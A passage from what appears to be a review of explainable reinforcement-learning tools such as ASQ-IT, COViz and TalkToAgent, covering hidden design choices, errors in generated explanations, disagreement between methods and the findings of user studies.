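The same observer model can change what the agent does. In earlier work, Persiani and Hellström rewarded an agent for actions that revealed its policy. As they increased this reward, the agent's success in crossing the grid fell from 99 to 87 per cent, so making a car's driving easier to understand may also make it worse.

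### When the tools disagree

All these systems depend on choices a person made beforehand. The causal graphs are the clearest example, but someone also chose the search terms in ASQ-IT and the reward sources in experiential explanations. If such a choice leaves something out, the explanation leaves it out too, and the user gets no warning.

Fluent text makes such gaps harder to notice. In one of the water-tank questions, the user asked whether reversing the pump changes would stop the first tank's level from briefly moving the wrong way before it approached its target. Kim and colleagues report that, in simulation, the reversal prevented this immediately but worsened the same problem in the second tank and control overall. The full answer in their appendix omits the benefit and describes the reversal as making the problem worse, which would have misled an operator who cared mainly about the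 first tank.

The StarCraft sentence has a similar flaw. It gives 18 as the optimal number of allied units, but the working for that example in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives 5. "Optimal" is also too strong, because the method takes such numbers from a tree that only imitates the agent. Milani and colleagues warn against such wording because describing a correlation as a cause can mislead people.

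Disagreement between tools can be the most useful result. Suppose SHAP shows that the car approaching on the left hardly affected the decision to pull out, while a simulation shows that this car had to brake hard. An engineer would want to see both results, because together they suggest that the agent ignores approaching traffic. A language model asked for one short, coherent answer may play down the disagreement or mention only one result.

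Errors can also pass from one component to the next. Kim and colleagues found a mistake in their SHAP code after producing an example for the paper. Correcting it slightly changed the numbers and the explanation, but not their conclusions, and there had been no sign of the mistake in the original text. Even small error rates add up. If an answer needs five steps, and each is independently right 97.5 per cent of the time, all five will be right only 88 per cent of the time.

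### One explanation at a time

There is little evidence that showing explanations one at a time works better than showing them together. More than half the people in the second COViz study ranked the combined display last, but none of these prototypes' user studies compared the same explanations shown both ways or measured workload under both conditions.

The studies of ASQ-IT suggest that asking questions takes effort too. People needed about ten minutes of training and, on average, rated the tool's efficiency as neutral. In the last part of the fault-finding task, students with queries watched 30 clips on average, while those with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV watched 47, but the students with queries also had to think of about six queries. Amitai and colleagues suggest that queries may add needless mental load for someone who wants only a general picture. They propose starting with a strategy summary,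 then using queries to investigate whatever looks odd and saliency maps or reward bars to examine single decisions.

That order would help with the main drawback of waiting for questions, which is that people have to know what to ask. Four of the five students who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips included the correct trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight who used queries, although with so few students this could be chance. A passenger whose car has failed to detect a motorcycle has no reason to ask about the sensors, and TalkToAgent responds only to questions, so it would not report the problem.
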